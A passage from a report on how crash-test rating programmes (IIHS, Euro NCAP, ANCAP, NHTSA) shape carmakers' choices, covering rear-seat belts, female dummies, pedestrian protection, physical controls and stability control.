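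A sensor in the rear dummy records how far the belt compresses the ribs. If the belt lies higher, farther from the sensor, the reading falls even if the passenger is no safer. IIHS therefore started the programme with a simple rule that capped the chest score at marginal if a pressure mat showed the belt above a cutoff height. In February 2024 it switched to a "chest index", which corrects the compression reading for the distance between belt and sensor. It also raised the cutoff by 10 millimetres and began counting belt height in its rating of how well the restraints controlled the dummy. Five ratings went up and eight went down, including the RAV4's, which fell from acceptable to marginal.

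There is no sign that carmakers had moved belts upward to exploit the old scoring. IIHS had told them before the launch that most of these changes were coming, so moving the belts would not have helped for long. The institute kept its belt tension measurement, which makes a good rating very difficult without devices such as tensioners and force limiters. In practice, the scoring comes fairly close to prescribing a particular solution for the back seat, although IIHS said in 2019 that it was not doing so.

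### Awards and a changed buckle

IIHS then made rear-seat protection a requirement for its awards. In 2025 a vehicle needed a good rating in the updated test for Top Safety Pick+ and an acceptable one for Top Safety Pick. In 2026 both awards require a good rating. Even so, IIHS had given awards to 63 vehicles by March 2026, compared with 48 a year earlier. The winners include the Honda HR-V and Hyundai Tucson, which were rated poor in 2022, and the Subaru Forester, which was rated marginal. Some of these improvements may have come with redesigns that were due anyway.

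The Hyundai Palisade is a clearer example. In May, IIHS (2026) gave the 2026 model a Top Safety Pick+ award, but only for vehicles built after November 2025, when Hyundai changed the rear seat belt buckles. Earlier Palisades are rated acceptable, which was enough for the lower award under the 2025 rule but is not enough for either award now. Hyundai changed the buckles partway through a model year, at about the time the threshold rose, so it looks as if it did this for the test, though it may have had other reasons as well.

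No minivans and only two large pickups were among the winners in March. IIHS reports that rear-seat performance remains a problem for many models in both classes. Families buy minivans largely to carry people in the back, so if demand alone could produce good rear belts, minivans should have had them first. But buyers in a showroom can't see whether a belt has a force limiter.

Consumer Reports also rewards makers in its ratings for putting proven front-seat technology in the back. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that Euro NCAP has used a small-female dummy in both the front and rear seats since January 2015. Several of the 15 SUVs came from companies that also sell in Europe, yet nearly eight years of European testing had not brought good rear protection to most of the American vehicles. If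 the European versions of the same models had better rear belts in 2022, that would be strong evidence that makers fit better belts where someone tests for them.

### One man, scaled down

Early dummy designers concentrated on a midsize man, then scaled that design down to a small woman and up to a large man, according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The male dummy in federal tests is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 170 pounds (the podcast *America needs fat dummies*, 2026). The small-female dummy is 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds (Dealership Guy, *Transportation Department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy*, 2025). It is a 5th-percentile dummy, smaller than about 95 percent of women.

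Size matters because a belt needs more force to stop a heavier person. To slow down at the same rate, a 108-pound woman needs about 64 percent of the force that a 170-pound man needs. A force limiter that starts to give at a level that suits the man may hardly give at all for the woman, and if the maker sets it low enough for her, the man may travel too far forward. This is a simplification, since airbags and sitting position matter too, but tuning a restraint to one body can make it worse for another.

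Scaling also gets the shape wrong. Chris O'Connor, the head of Humanetics, the leading dummy manufacturer, said that a woman's pelvis is more rounded than a man's and does not hold the belt in the same way. NHTSA and Humanetics built the first three prototypes of a new small-female dummy, the THOR-05F, between 2015 and 2018. Humanetics sells the new dummy, so O'Connor has a commercial interest, but the measurements support him. Engineers score a dummy by comparing its responses with those of donated human bodies in matching laboratory impacts, and a lower score means a closer match. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 1.21 for the THOR-05F and 2.66 for the existing small-female dummy. For the chest, the scores are 1.50 and 4.25.

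Durability was the biggest obstacle. NHTSA tested the 2018 version of the dummy at 35 mph in a rear seat whose belt had no tensioner or force limiter. The test left the dummy with permanently bent ribs and broken instruments. A redesigned version had no major damage after the same test.

The THOR-05F has a better shape but still represents a very small woman, and an average woman falls between the two standard sizes. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) describes tests at 16 km/h with dummies of an average woman and an average man, in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, the seats had differed significantly in how well they protected women and men from neck injury. The two dummies responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that results for one sex don't adequately predict results for the other. The tests covered only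 two seats and one low speed, so they provide evidence only about whiplash.

### Women's injuries

Women in crash records have more injuries than men, but they also tend to crash in different vehicles and in different ways. Automotive Fleet reported that in IIHS's raw figures for frontal crashes, women were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to have a serious one. More than 20 percent of the men crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the women, according to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*. Men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle when one vehicle hit the back or side of another, and the striking vehicle is the safer one to be in.

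In *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) tried to remove these differences from federal records of crashes from 1998 to 2015 by either adjusting for vehicle and crash type or restricting the sample to comparable crashes. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were still 2.23 times men's. Their odds of a serious injury other than to the arms and legs were about equal to men's, at 0.98 times, although the plausible range ran from 0.56 to 1.7. Much of the remaining difference was in the legs, where women were more than two and a half times as likely as men to have a moderate injury.

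A newer and larger study, *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), came to a similar conclusion. It analysed crashes from 2000 to 2022 for NHTSA, using 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 1.46 times men's (range 1.18 to 1.81). Their odds of death were 0.82 times men's, but this difference was not statistically significant. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 models and men in none, whereas chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction.

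There are two reasons for caution. About 68 percent of the occupants were missing at least one relevant piece of information, which the researchers had to estimate statistically. They also adjusted for height and body mass index, so the models compare women with men of similar build. If women are at greater risk partly because they are shorter than the body that makers design for, this adjustment hides some of that risk.

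### Did women benefit from tests on a male dummy?

Deaths are easier to follow over time. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) used data on 255,566 vehicles that crashed from 1975 to 2019. Each had a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died.

Noh and colleagues compared driver deaths with passenger deaths in the same crashes. Suppose that among cars with a woman driving and a man beside her, 60 drivers die for every 50 passengers, a ratio of 1.2. Among cars with two men, 50 drivers die for every 50 passengers, a ratio of 1.0. The women drivers' risk of death is then 20 percent higher than the men's. Comparing people in the same vehicle and crash removes most of the confounding from pickups and striking vehicles. The researchers also used regression models to account for age.

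The table sets their estimates, averaged over drivers and front passengers, beside the dates when small-female dummies entered the main American tests.

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death | Small-female dummy introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985–1989 | 21.3% | None |
| 1990–1994 | 21.6% | None |
| 1995–1999 | 13.6% | None |
| 2000–2004 | 9.7% | IIHS side test and federal frontal rule, 2003 |
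| 2005–2009 | 10.0% | None |
| 2010–2014 | 8.0% | Federal side rule, 2010; NHTSA's ratings, model year 2011 |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | None |

The last figure has a margin of error of plus or minus 9.8 points, so the final drop may be noise, but the longer trend is solid. For model years 2010 to 2020 together, the extra risk was 6.3 percent, significantly below the 18.3 percent for all earlier years. NHTSA's 2013 estimate of 17 percent is based mostly on old cars, since 78 percent of the vehicles in its data had no airbags.

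Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, give a less optimistic estimate, putting the extra risk for 25-year-old women in cars at about 12 percent in crashes from 2010 to 2020. Their result is compatible with that of Noh and colleagues, because Abrams and Bass grouped crashes by the year they happened, which brings in many older cars, and Noh and colleagues found that the gap is generally widest among the young.

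Female dummies probably weren't the main reason the gap narrowed. It shrank by 8 points between the early and late 1990s, before any of these tests used one, and by another 4 points in the next group of vehicles, though makers may have designed some of those with the 2003 rule in mind. The gap then barely moved for a decade.

Equipment explains the pattern better. Among belted occupants, women's extra risk was 21.0 percent without airbags, 9.7 percent with front airbags, and 5.8 percent with airbags, belt tensioners and force limiters. Makers developed much of this equipment while frontal tests used a male dummy, but women benefited because they had the same airbags and belts. Newer cars also protect men better, so a narrowing gap means women's risk fell proportionally more. Brumbelow and Jermakian likewise found that women benefited at least as much as men from safer vehicle designs for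 most types of injury.

Protection developed for the standard dummy also helped people with different bodies, but ratings explain only part of that improvement because the law required front airbags. NHTSA's *Newer Cars Appear to Significantly Reduce Gender Disparities in Crash Outcomes* credits stronger federal standards and dates the improvement from model year 2000, although the agency's own estimates of the gender disparity had begun to fall before then.

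Rear passengers did not share in these gains because their belts are separate parts. The money a maker spends on tensioners for the front seats covers none of the work in the back. In the multitask model, *k* was negative for a woman in the driver's seat and probably close to zero for anyone behind her.

The spillover was also incomplete. When a car was struck on the occupant's side, women's extra risk stayed at about 20 percent, even in cars with side airbags. IIHS has used a small-female dummy in its side test since 2003, so using one does not guarantee that the gap closes. Moderate leg injuries rarely kill anyone, so the death figures don't reflect them.

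### Female dummies in American rules and Euro NCAP's tests

American law already requires frontal crash tests with the older small-female dummy. NHTSA finalised changes to that dummy's specifications in January 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy Incorporation by Reference* (2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the release of the design for the newer THOR-05F that November, but will consider using the dummy in federal standards only after publishing a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gives 2027 or 2028 as the earliest expected date for its use in new-car testing. Carmakers can buy and experiment with the dummy before then.

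As of its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA was still working out which THOR-05F readings should count as dangerous, and it had not yet tested the improved version in a range of production vehicles. The WorldSID-05F, a matching dummy for side impacts, was further behind, with a second redesign of its chest in production. NHTSA was also collecting data to help it decide whether it needs a dummy of an average woman.

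Euro NCAP has moved faster, using the equipment it already has. Ellway and colleagues write that makers design restraints mainly for a mid-sized man because legislation requires nothing else. In Euro NCAP's 2026 tests, a small female dummy sits beside an average male dummy in the driver's seat in a 50 km/h crash into a moving barrier. In a new 35 km/h crash, a small female dummy is in the driver's seat, an average male dummy sits beside it, and a second small female dummy sits in the back. Euro NCAP chose the lower speed because many injuries, especially among older people, happen in fairly mild crashes.

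Crashing a car for every combination of body and speed would cost too much, so makers run two further tests on a sled, which reproduces the forces of a crash without destroying a car. Each sled test has a large-male dummy in one of the seats. Computer simulations cover other combinations, once the sled results confirm that the models are accurate. Euro NCAP also sets chest limits by age. At 35 and 50 km/h, the small-female dummy's chest may compress by no more than 34 millimetres, a limit derived from the injury risk of a 65-year-old. A belt that holds an average man well at 50 km/h can still lose points if it is too stiff for an older, lighter woman at 35 km/h.

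## Euro NCAP's star formula, pedestrian protection and physical controls

Since it began rating cars in 1997, Euro NCAP has tested how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian. Until 2009, it published the result as a separate rating alongside the one for occupants. That year it merged the two into a single star rating, at first without changing the pedestrian test. This makes it possible to examine whether carmakers respond to a published result alone, or only when it counts toward the overall rating.

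### A rating that buyers could ignore

In the pedestrian test, technicians launch separate head and leg forms, rather than a whole dummy, at the front of the car to imitate a crash at 40 km/h. Head forms that weigh as much as a child's or an adult's head strike the bonnet and windscreen area, and leg forms strike the bumper and the front edge of the bonnet. The head tests are worth 24 points and the leg tests 12. Until 2009, Euro NCAP converted the total into a pedestrian rating of up to four stars.

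After ten years, cars rated far better for protecting adult occupants than for protecting pedestrians. Carsales' *Euro NCAP retains five-star scoring* (2008) reports that 97 percent of the cars tested in the previous year had five stars for adult occupants, while none had four stars for pedestrians. The 97 percent figure is doubtful and probably includes four-star cars, because in Euro NCAP's own sample of 139 cars tested from 2005 onward, 60 had five adult stars and 67 had four. The poor pedestrian results are better documented. In slides on its achievements, Euro NCAP reported that 67 percent of cars tested in 2007 and 2008 had only two pedestrian stars.

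Carmakers already knew how to protect pedestrians better. Pastor used the pedestrian scores of 203 cars in *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP*. The 2005 Citroën C6 scored 28 of 36 points, while the 2004 BMW 5 Series, also an expensive car from an experienced company, scored 2.

The most likely reason for the neglect is that buyers pay to protect themselves and their children but gain little from a softer bonnet, which protects pedestrians. In the multitask model, the ordinary motive *m* for this kind of work is small, and a separate rating that buyers could ignore added only a small reward *s*.

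### The 2009 formula

Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, set out the new formula in 2008. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*, he wrote that the success in adult protection was hiding slower progress elsewhere from consumers. The formula has four areas, each scored as a percentage of the available points. Adult protection counts for 50 percent of the overall score, child protection for 20, pedestrian protection for 20 and "safety assist" for 10. Safety assist covers seat belt reminders, speed limiters and electronic stability control, which had to be standard equipment for a car to earn five stars.

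Euro NCAP also considered weighting all four areas equally. It gave safety assist the least weight because that area had few features yet, and because Euro NCAP would check only whether a car had stability control, not how well the system worked.

A car also had to reach a minimum in every area. Euro NCAP planned to raise these minimums in steps, because a sudden drop in ratings might confuse buyers or discourage makers from taking part. For five stars, the plan was:

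| Minimum for five stars | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Adult protection | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Child protection | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Pedestrian protection | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Safety assist | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Euro NCAP kept to the plan. Its review of 2009 (Euro NCAP, 2010) gives the same adult, child and pedestrian minimums for 2009 and 2010, and the trade news site Just Auto gives the same five figures for 2012.

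Take a car that scores 90 percent for adults, 80 for children, 30 for pedestrians and 70 for safety assist. Its overall score is:

0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 74

Under the 2009 rules, this car meets every minimum for five stars and gets five. Under the 2010 rules, it gets four because its overall score is one point below the five-star minimum and its pedestrian score is ten points below. Under the 2012 rules, its overall score still qualifies for four stars, but it gets three because four stars now require a pedestrian score of 50 percent.

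The maker can recover both lost stars by working on the front of the car. If the pedestrian score rises from 30 to 60, the overall score rises to 80 and the car has five stars again under the 2012 rules. A perfect adult protection score would instead raise the overall score to 79, but the car would stay at three stars. Under the old system, improving pedestrian protection would not have changed the adult stars.

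The minimums matter more here than the weights. With weights alone, a car that scored zero for pedestrian protection and full marks elsewhere would have scored 80 percent overall, enough for five stars in 2012. The pedestrian minimum prevents makers from using better airbags to make up for poor pedestrian protection.

Van Ratingen estimated how 127 existing cars with four or five stars for adult occupant protection would score under later rules. Twenty-one cars would have earned five stars under the 2009 rules, four cars would have done so under the 2010 rules, and none would have under the 2012 rules. He had to assume some of the equipment and neck-injury results, and pedestrian scores were not the only reason cars fell short. Still, carmakers could see in 2008 that almost none of their current designs would keep five stars for long.

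Pedestrian scores changed little in the first results under the new formula. Euro NCAP's review lists 48 cars with results published in 2009, and their pedestrian scores average about 47 percent. On the old scale, roughly a third would have had three or four stars, compared with about a quarter of the cars tested in 2008. All 48 cleared the 25 percent minimum, and only the Volvo C30, at 26 percent, was close to it, so there is no sign that makers had aimed at that threshold. Most of these cars were probably too far along to redesign when the formula came out. Fourteen would have missed the 2010 minimum, and only eight reached the 60 percent required in 2012.

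Some makers then moved ahead of the deadline. Electronic Specifier's *Euro NCAP Announces The Results For Twelve New Vehicles* lists the BMW 1 Series, Mercedes M-Class and Toyota Yaris as scoring above 60 percent before that minimum took effect. The 2010 version of the BMW 5 Series scored 28 points, up from 2 for the 2004 version.

### Softer bonnets and deeper bumpers

The longest record of pedestrian scores comes from the Australasian New Car Assessment Program (ANCAP), which rates cars sold in Australia and New Zealand. ANCAP adopted Euro NCAP's pedestrian protocol in 1999 and bases about half of its ratings on tests that Euro NCAP carried out. *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP* (Paine and colleagues) reports that the average score, out of 36 points, rose from 7.5 in 2001 to 25 in 2017.

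Two of the researchers had run these tests for years and saw how the cars changed. A bonnet protects a pedestrian's head by giving way, but only if nothing hard is just below it. Makers tuned the bonnet to crumple and lowered or moved the parts underneath, such as suspension towers, batteries and engine intakes. The rear edge of the bonnet traditionally rested on stiff structure near the firewall. Some makers moved the top of the firewall lower and farther back, and sealed the gap with a plastic part that collapses. Where the engine left too little room, they fitted bonnets that pop up in a crash to create the space.

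To protect the lower leg, carmakers added foam or crushable parts behind the bumper and a stiff, low rail that keeps the leg from bending under the car. To protect the upper leg, they moved the bonnet latch and radiator support rearward. They also replaced glass headlights with plastic ones on breakaway tabs.

Most of the pedestrian protection was cheap. Paine and colleagues cite British research from 2006 that put the cost of meeting a United Nations pedestrian rule at 27 euros for a small family car and 47 euros for a large SUV. Sports and executive cars might need a pop-up bonnet, which costs more, and a high score may also cost more than just meeting the rule. Even so, these sums suggest that cost was not the reason carmakers had held back for a decade. The cost stays low if engineers consider pedestrians before they fix the position of everything under the bonnet.

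A pickup's test result also weakened carmakers' claim that tall vehicles were hard to design for pedestrian tests. In 2011 ANCAP set easier pedestrian requirements for pickups and other tall vehicles because of that claim. Soon afterward, the Ford Ranger pickup earned the highest pedestrian score Euro NCAP had given any vehicle up to then.

Many carmakers also appointed specialist pedestrian protection engineers, who often attended the ANCAP tests. This is fairly direct evidence that the companies were designing for the test, though they may have had other reasons too.

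### Laws, earlier gains and changing tests

The 2009 formula cannot have caused the whole rise. Paine and colleagues put the average at about 18 points by 2011, so more than half of the gain came before pedestrian scores counted toward ANCAP's stars in 2012, and part of it came before Euro NCAP's change. Separate publication may therefore have had some effect. But luxury models tested in Europe dominated the earliest ANCAP ratings, which makes the starting point unreliable. The figures of 7.5 and 25 also come from a straight line fitted to all the years, which cannot show whether progress sped up after 2009.

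Changes to the test obscure the trend further. A revision in 2010 generally lowered scores, and in 2015 ANCAP introduced a new lower leg form and different conditions for the upper leg. The Citroën C4 scored 22 points in its 2004 version and 15 in its 2010 version, a drop that may reflect the stricter test as much as a worse car. Paine and colleagues did not correct for these changes, and they think the real improvement was slightly larger than the scores indicate.

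The law is the most serious rival explanation. European rules on pedestrian protection applied to new models from October 2005, and the United Nations published its international rule in 2009. Australia never enforced that rule, but most cars sold there also had to satisfy regulators in Europe or Japan. Some makers fitted a pop-up bonnet as standard in those markets but left it off in Australia, which suggests the law was their reason for fitting it.

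The scores help separate the effect of the law from that of the ratings. A car that just meets the United Nations rule would score about 18 points. Five stars require at least 60 percent, or 21.6 points, and the average score was 25 by 2017. The law could explain a rise to 18, and perhaps slightly more if makers left a safety margin. It explains the next seven points less well, and Paine and colleagues attribute most of those to the rating programmes.

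ANCAP tightened its requirement during the same period, from 9.5 pedestrian points for five stars in 2012 to 18.5 in 2014. In 2012 the mining company BHP began to require five-star vehicles for its own fleet and for contractors on its sites. BHP was presumably thinking of its workers inside the vehicles. But because the stars now included pedestrian protection, its policy also gave carmakers a reason to protect pedestrians, which it would not have done if pedestrian protection had been rated separately.

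Higher scores seem to mean fewer serious injuries. Pastor, at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, matched the scores with 7,576 cars that had hit pedestrians in German towns from 2009 to 2011. The pedestrian's risk of death was 0.58 percent for cars scoring 5 points and 0.37 percent for cars scoring 22, while the risk of serious injury fell from 27.4 to 22.9 percent. The study covered only people aged 6 to 64 who were crossing urban roads, but more than half of the pedestrians killed in Germany were 65 or older.

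Pastor found no significant additional benefit from the 2005 European rules. This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because he compared cars with the same pedestrian score. Any benefit the law produced by raising scores would be counted as a benefit of the scores.

Paine and colleagues combined this study with four others to estimate the effect of the whole rise from 7.5 to 25 points. They report a 29 percent reduction in serious injuries in their conclusion but 21 percent in their abstract. Both figures are rough because the estimate assumes that every extra point helps equally, and because many Australian states also lowered residential speed limits during those years.

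### The American exception

NHTSA's star ratings never covered pedestrian protection. In the United States, annual deaths of people in passenger vehicles fell by 18 percent between 2001 and 2021, from 32,043 to 26,325. Pedestrian deaths rose by 51 percent, from 4,901 to 7,388, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). In Germany, where both the European rating and the European law applied, the number of pedestrians killed by cars fell by 40 percent over roughly the first decade of that period.

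The contrast fits the idea that carmakers neglect what nobody scores, but it is weak evidence for it. Pedestrian deaths also depend on how much people walk, how fast traffic moves, how large the vehicles are and how many crashes happen in the dark. Pastor found that the risk of death was more than twice as high in the dark.

In November 2024 NHTSA decided to add a pedestrian test from model year 2026, using most of Euro NCAP's methods and injury limits. Carmakers submit their own test results, NHTSA checks some of them, and the agency lists the vehicles that pass on its website. NHTSA describes pass or fail as temporary and intends to replace it with a comparative rating. The result does not affect the star ratings, which have not changed so far. Audi's announcement of five stars for the A6 e-tron in the 2026 American programme lists only frontal crashes, side crashes and rollover.

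This arrangement resembles Europe's before 2009 but gives buyers less detail, since they can't distinguish a car that barely passes from one that does much better. A maker whose car fails the test can still advertise five stars. If European experience is a guide, the test will have a modest effect until NHTSA includes it in the overall rating.

### Four minimums instead of an average

Euro NCAP replaced the 2009 formula in 2026. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2025) divides the rating into four stages, each worth 100 points. Safe Driving covers features that keep the driver attentive and the occupants belted, Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and steering, Crash Protection covers the crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers rescue. A car's stars now depend on its weakest stage, measured against that stage's minimum, rather than on a weighted average. However, a surplus of up to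 5 points in one of the first three stages can make up for a shortfall in the stage next to it.

| Minimum for five stars | 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Driving | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash Avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash Protection | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The head and leg tests are now worth 20 of the 100 Crash Protection points and have no minimum score of their own for any star rating, but two other rules limit how far a maker can neglect them. A car that scores fewer than 10 of the 20 points also loses 20 Crash Avoidance points that it would otherwise earn by braking for pedestrians and cyclists. A car also can't get five stars if every test location for one body region, such as the adult head, gets the worst result.

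The first rule is fairly mild in 2026. A car with 8 of the 20 points could still earn five stars if it scored 72 of the other 80 Crash Protection points and 70 of the remaining 80 Crash Avoidance points. From 2027 it would need nearly all of those 80 Crash Avoidance points, which makes 10 of 20 the practical minimum. Euro NCAP introduced the rule because soft fronts and automatic braking work better together. The rule also keeps carmakers from relying on sensors alone.

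### Buttons worth five points

The new scheme also gives points for physical controls, after years of carmakers moving more functions onto touchscreens. The longer a driver looks away from the road to adjust something, the higher the risk of a crash. When Euro NCAP announced the idea, it named five functions: indicators, hazard lights, horn, windscreen wipers and the emergency call button. *Euro NCAP to punish manufacturers for excessive touchscreen controls* (newmobility.news, 2024) noted that these points would hardly affect the overall result.

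Controls are worth 5 of the 100 Safe Driving points. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) splits these evenly between driving controls and controls for comfort and entertainment. A car earns one point only if its indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call and horn all have physical controls. The demisters, mirrors, and front and rear wipers are together worth half a point. A control counts as physical only if it moves when the driver operates it and the driver can find it by touch. Temperature and fan speed controls can earn their points on a touchscreen if they are always visible and large enough.

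A car without any dedicated physical controls can still score 95 points in Safe Driving, and it needs only 60 for five stars in 2026. Some reports made the rule sound much stricter. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, wrote in its *Euro NCAP* that makers "must provide dedicated physical controls" to secure a top rating, and the British motoring organisation RAC made a similar claim.

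The results confirm how little the controls count. iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026), a Polish report on the October round, compares the control scores of that round with earlier ones:

| Model | Results published | Controls score | Stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW iX3 | July 2026 | 100% | 5 |
| Zeekr 7GT | July 2026 | 20% | 5 |
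| CUPRA Raval | September 2026 | 80% | 4, or 5 with optional safety pack |
| Geely E2 | September 2026 | 80% | 5 |
| AION UT | September 2026 | 20% | 5 |
| Leapmotor B05 | September 2026 | 0% | 5 |
| Audi Q7 | October 2026 | 100% | 5 |
| XPENG X9 | October 2026 | 20% | 5 |

Durán (2026) reports in *El Audi Q7 logra un 100% en el nuevo sistema* that the third car in the October round, the Kia EV2, also did well on controls and earned five stars. The Raval, which has good controls, is the only car in the table with fewer than five stars in its standard form. The Zeekr even beat the BMW in Safe Driving as a whole, by 79 percent to 73, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). The Zeekr's driver monitoring system detected distraction better, and driver monitoring is worth 25 points.

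A car with a normal indicator stalk can also get a low score. If the 20 percent refers to the driving controls, as iMagazine's wording suggests, those cars earned 0.5 of 2.5 points and did not get the point for the first group. A touchscreen gear selector would be enough to lose that point.

Carmakers that restored buttons had reasons besides the rating. Audi returned to buttons and stalks in the Q7 after a wave of criticism, according to iMagazine. Drivers' complaints probably influenced the test as well. Euro NCAP (2025) said when it announced the new scheme that several changes responded to consumer feedback, and it cited that feedback in support of physical buttons. If the same complaints led Audi to bring back buttons and Euro NCAP to reward them, the Q7's perfect score is poor evidence that the points caused Audi's change.

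An earlier small reward had a similar pattern. From 2009, a speed limiter earned one of the seven safety assist points, or about 1.4 percent of the overall score. Euro NCAP singled out Citroën, Peugeot, Renault and Infiniti for fitting one that year. Three of the four are French, which looks more like a shared preference than a response to a reward open to every brand.

The points for physical controls haven't persuaded carmakers that prefer screens either. Auto Świat's *Euro NCAP kontroluje przyciski w autach. Porównała model niemiecki z chińskim* reports that Chinese brands are so far ignoring them, although the Geely E2 is an exception. It is early to judge, because engineers had probably settled the dashboards of many 2026 models before Euro NCAP published the detailed rules.

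The five points for controls will matter more as the minimums rise. A five-star car can lose 40 Safe Driving points in 2026 but only 20 from 2028, so giving up all five will use a quarter of that allowance instead of an eighth. Euro NCAP (2026) reported in September that the AION UT and Leapmotor B05 each scored 66 percent in Safe Driving, six points above this year's minimum but four below the 2027 minimum. Full marks for driving controls would give the B05 up to 2.5 of the four missing points, but its maker could also earn them with better driver monitoring or speed-limit recognition. Physical controls might return mainly where they are the cheapest way to reach the minimum.

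## Stability control, airbags and automatic braking across years and markets

Stability control had been on sale for 13 years when ANCAP, the Australasian rating programme, made it a condition for five stars in 2008. Euro NCAP did the same a year later. Neither programme can have caused the invention, but both may have brought the feature to ordinary cars sooner. This effect is hard to check because taxes, laws and industry promises were also encouraging carmakers to fit it.

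### How stability control spread

Stability control helps a driver whose car is starting to skid. The system compares the steering angle with the car's actual path 25 times a second, according to Bosch, which developed it with Daimler-Benz. If they diverge, the system cuts engine power and brakes individual wheels to bring the car back on course. The two companies began work on it separately in the 1980s and began working together in 1992. The first car with the system was the Mercedes S 600 coupé, in March 1995, according to Autocar Pro.

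A bad test result soon brought stability control to a much cheaper car. In 1997, a Mercedes A-Class tipped over when a tester for a Swedish magazine swerved abruptly, in what became known as the elk test. From February 1998, every new A-Class had stability control as standard, and Mercedes retrofitted the 18,000 cars it had already delivered, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Car Safety*. From 1999, the company fitted it to all its model series. The magazine's test was not part of a rating programme, and European law did not require stability control until more than a decade later.

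The table below shows how many new cars had stability control at each stage. The American figures are by model year and come from NHTSA (2007). The German and European figures come from Just Auto, and the Danish ones from ETSC's *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009). The European Commission describes the Swedish study, and SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, gives the dates of the European law.

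| Date | Event | New cars with stability control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | First car on sale | One model |
| 2003 | Swedish study finds 22% fewer crashes | US 10%, Denmark 30% |
| 2006 | US makers plan to reach 71% by 2011 | US 29% |
| April 2007 | US adopts a legal requirement | – |
| 2008 | ANCAP requires it for five stars | Denmark 90%, Germany 81%, Europe 55% |
| February 2009 | Euro NCAP requires it for five stars | – |
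| March 2009 | European Parliament votes for a legal requirement | – |
| September 2011 | US law covers nearly all new light vehicles | – |
| November 2011 | European law covers new models | – |
| November 2014 | European law covers all new cars | – |

Price probably explains much of the gap between Denmark and the rest of Europe. Danish buyers saw the same Euro NCAP ratings as other Europeans, and no law yet required stability control. But Denmark has one of Europe's highest car registration taxes. In 2003 it introduced a deduction for cars with stability control, and fitment tripled in five years. Demand from large customers can have a similar effect. The Swedish Road Administration would rent only cars with stability control and five stars for occupant protection, and Hertz, Avis and Europcar were upgrading their Swedish fleets to match.

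In the United States, NHTSA treated the makers' plan to reach 71 percent as what would have happened without a law. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule that made the system compulsory, estimates that stability control would eventually save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year, but attributes only 1,547 to 2,534 of them to the rule itself. This may understate the law's effect, because some makers may already have been preparing for a rule. Congress had ordered one on rollovers in 2005, a year before the makers submitted their plans, and its wording referred to "stability enhancing technologies".

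Automakers' plans also influenced the law. NHTSA first proposed that 30 percent of each maker's vehicles comply in the first year. It raised the figure to 55 percent after six makers showed it their production plans.

### What Euro NCAP's 2009 rule changed

More than half of new European cars already had stability control when Euro NCAP acted. Euro NCAP's rule required the system to be standard on 85 percent of a model's sales and at least optional on every variant. The 85 percent requirement would rise to 90 percent in 2010 and 95 percent in 2011, according to Autocar's *ESP for five-star crash test score*.

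The clearest evidence of an effect comes from the first six cars. In some countries, stability control was not available even as an option on some versions of the Mitsubishi Lancer and Subaru Impreza. After the assessment, both companies promised to change this, according to Euro NCAP's *New rating to play starring role in improving car safety* (2009). The law would not apply to new models for more than two years, or to existing ones for more than five. The change was modest, though. Making the system optional on the remaining variants let both companies avoid a lower rating, but buyers could still decline to pay for it.

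Euro NCAP claimed more than this by the end of the year. In November it published results for 12 cars. Only the Chevrolet Spark lacked standard stability control, and it missed five stars as a result. Euro NCAP's *2009 Safety Defying Brand Expectation* (2009) calls standard fitment on the other 11 "a direct result" of its incentive. That can't be true of the two Mercedes models, because Mercedes had already fitted the system across its range for ten years.

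The incentive probably mattered most for small, cheap cars. NHTSA estimated that stability control cost $111 for a car that already had antilock brakes and $479, including the brakes, for one that didn't. In Euro NCAP's 2009 results, five of the 48 cars fell below the 60 percent minimum for safety assist, the area that included stability control. Four of the five were small: the Spark, the Suzuki Alto, and the Citroën C3 and C3 Picasso. So some makers of small cars were still accepting a lower rating a year after the announcement.

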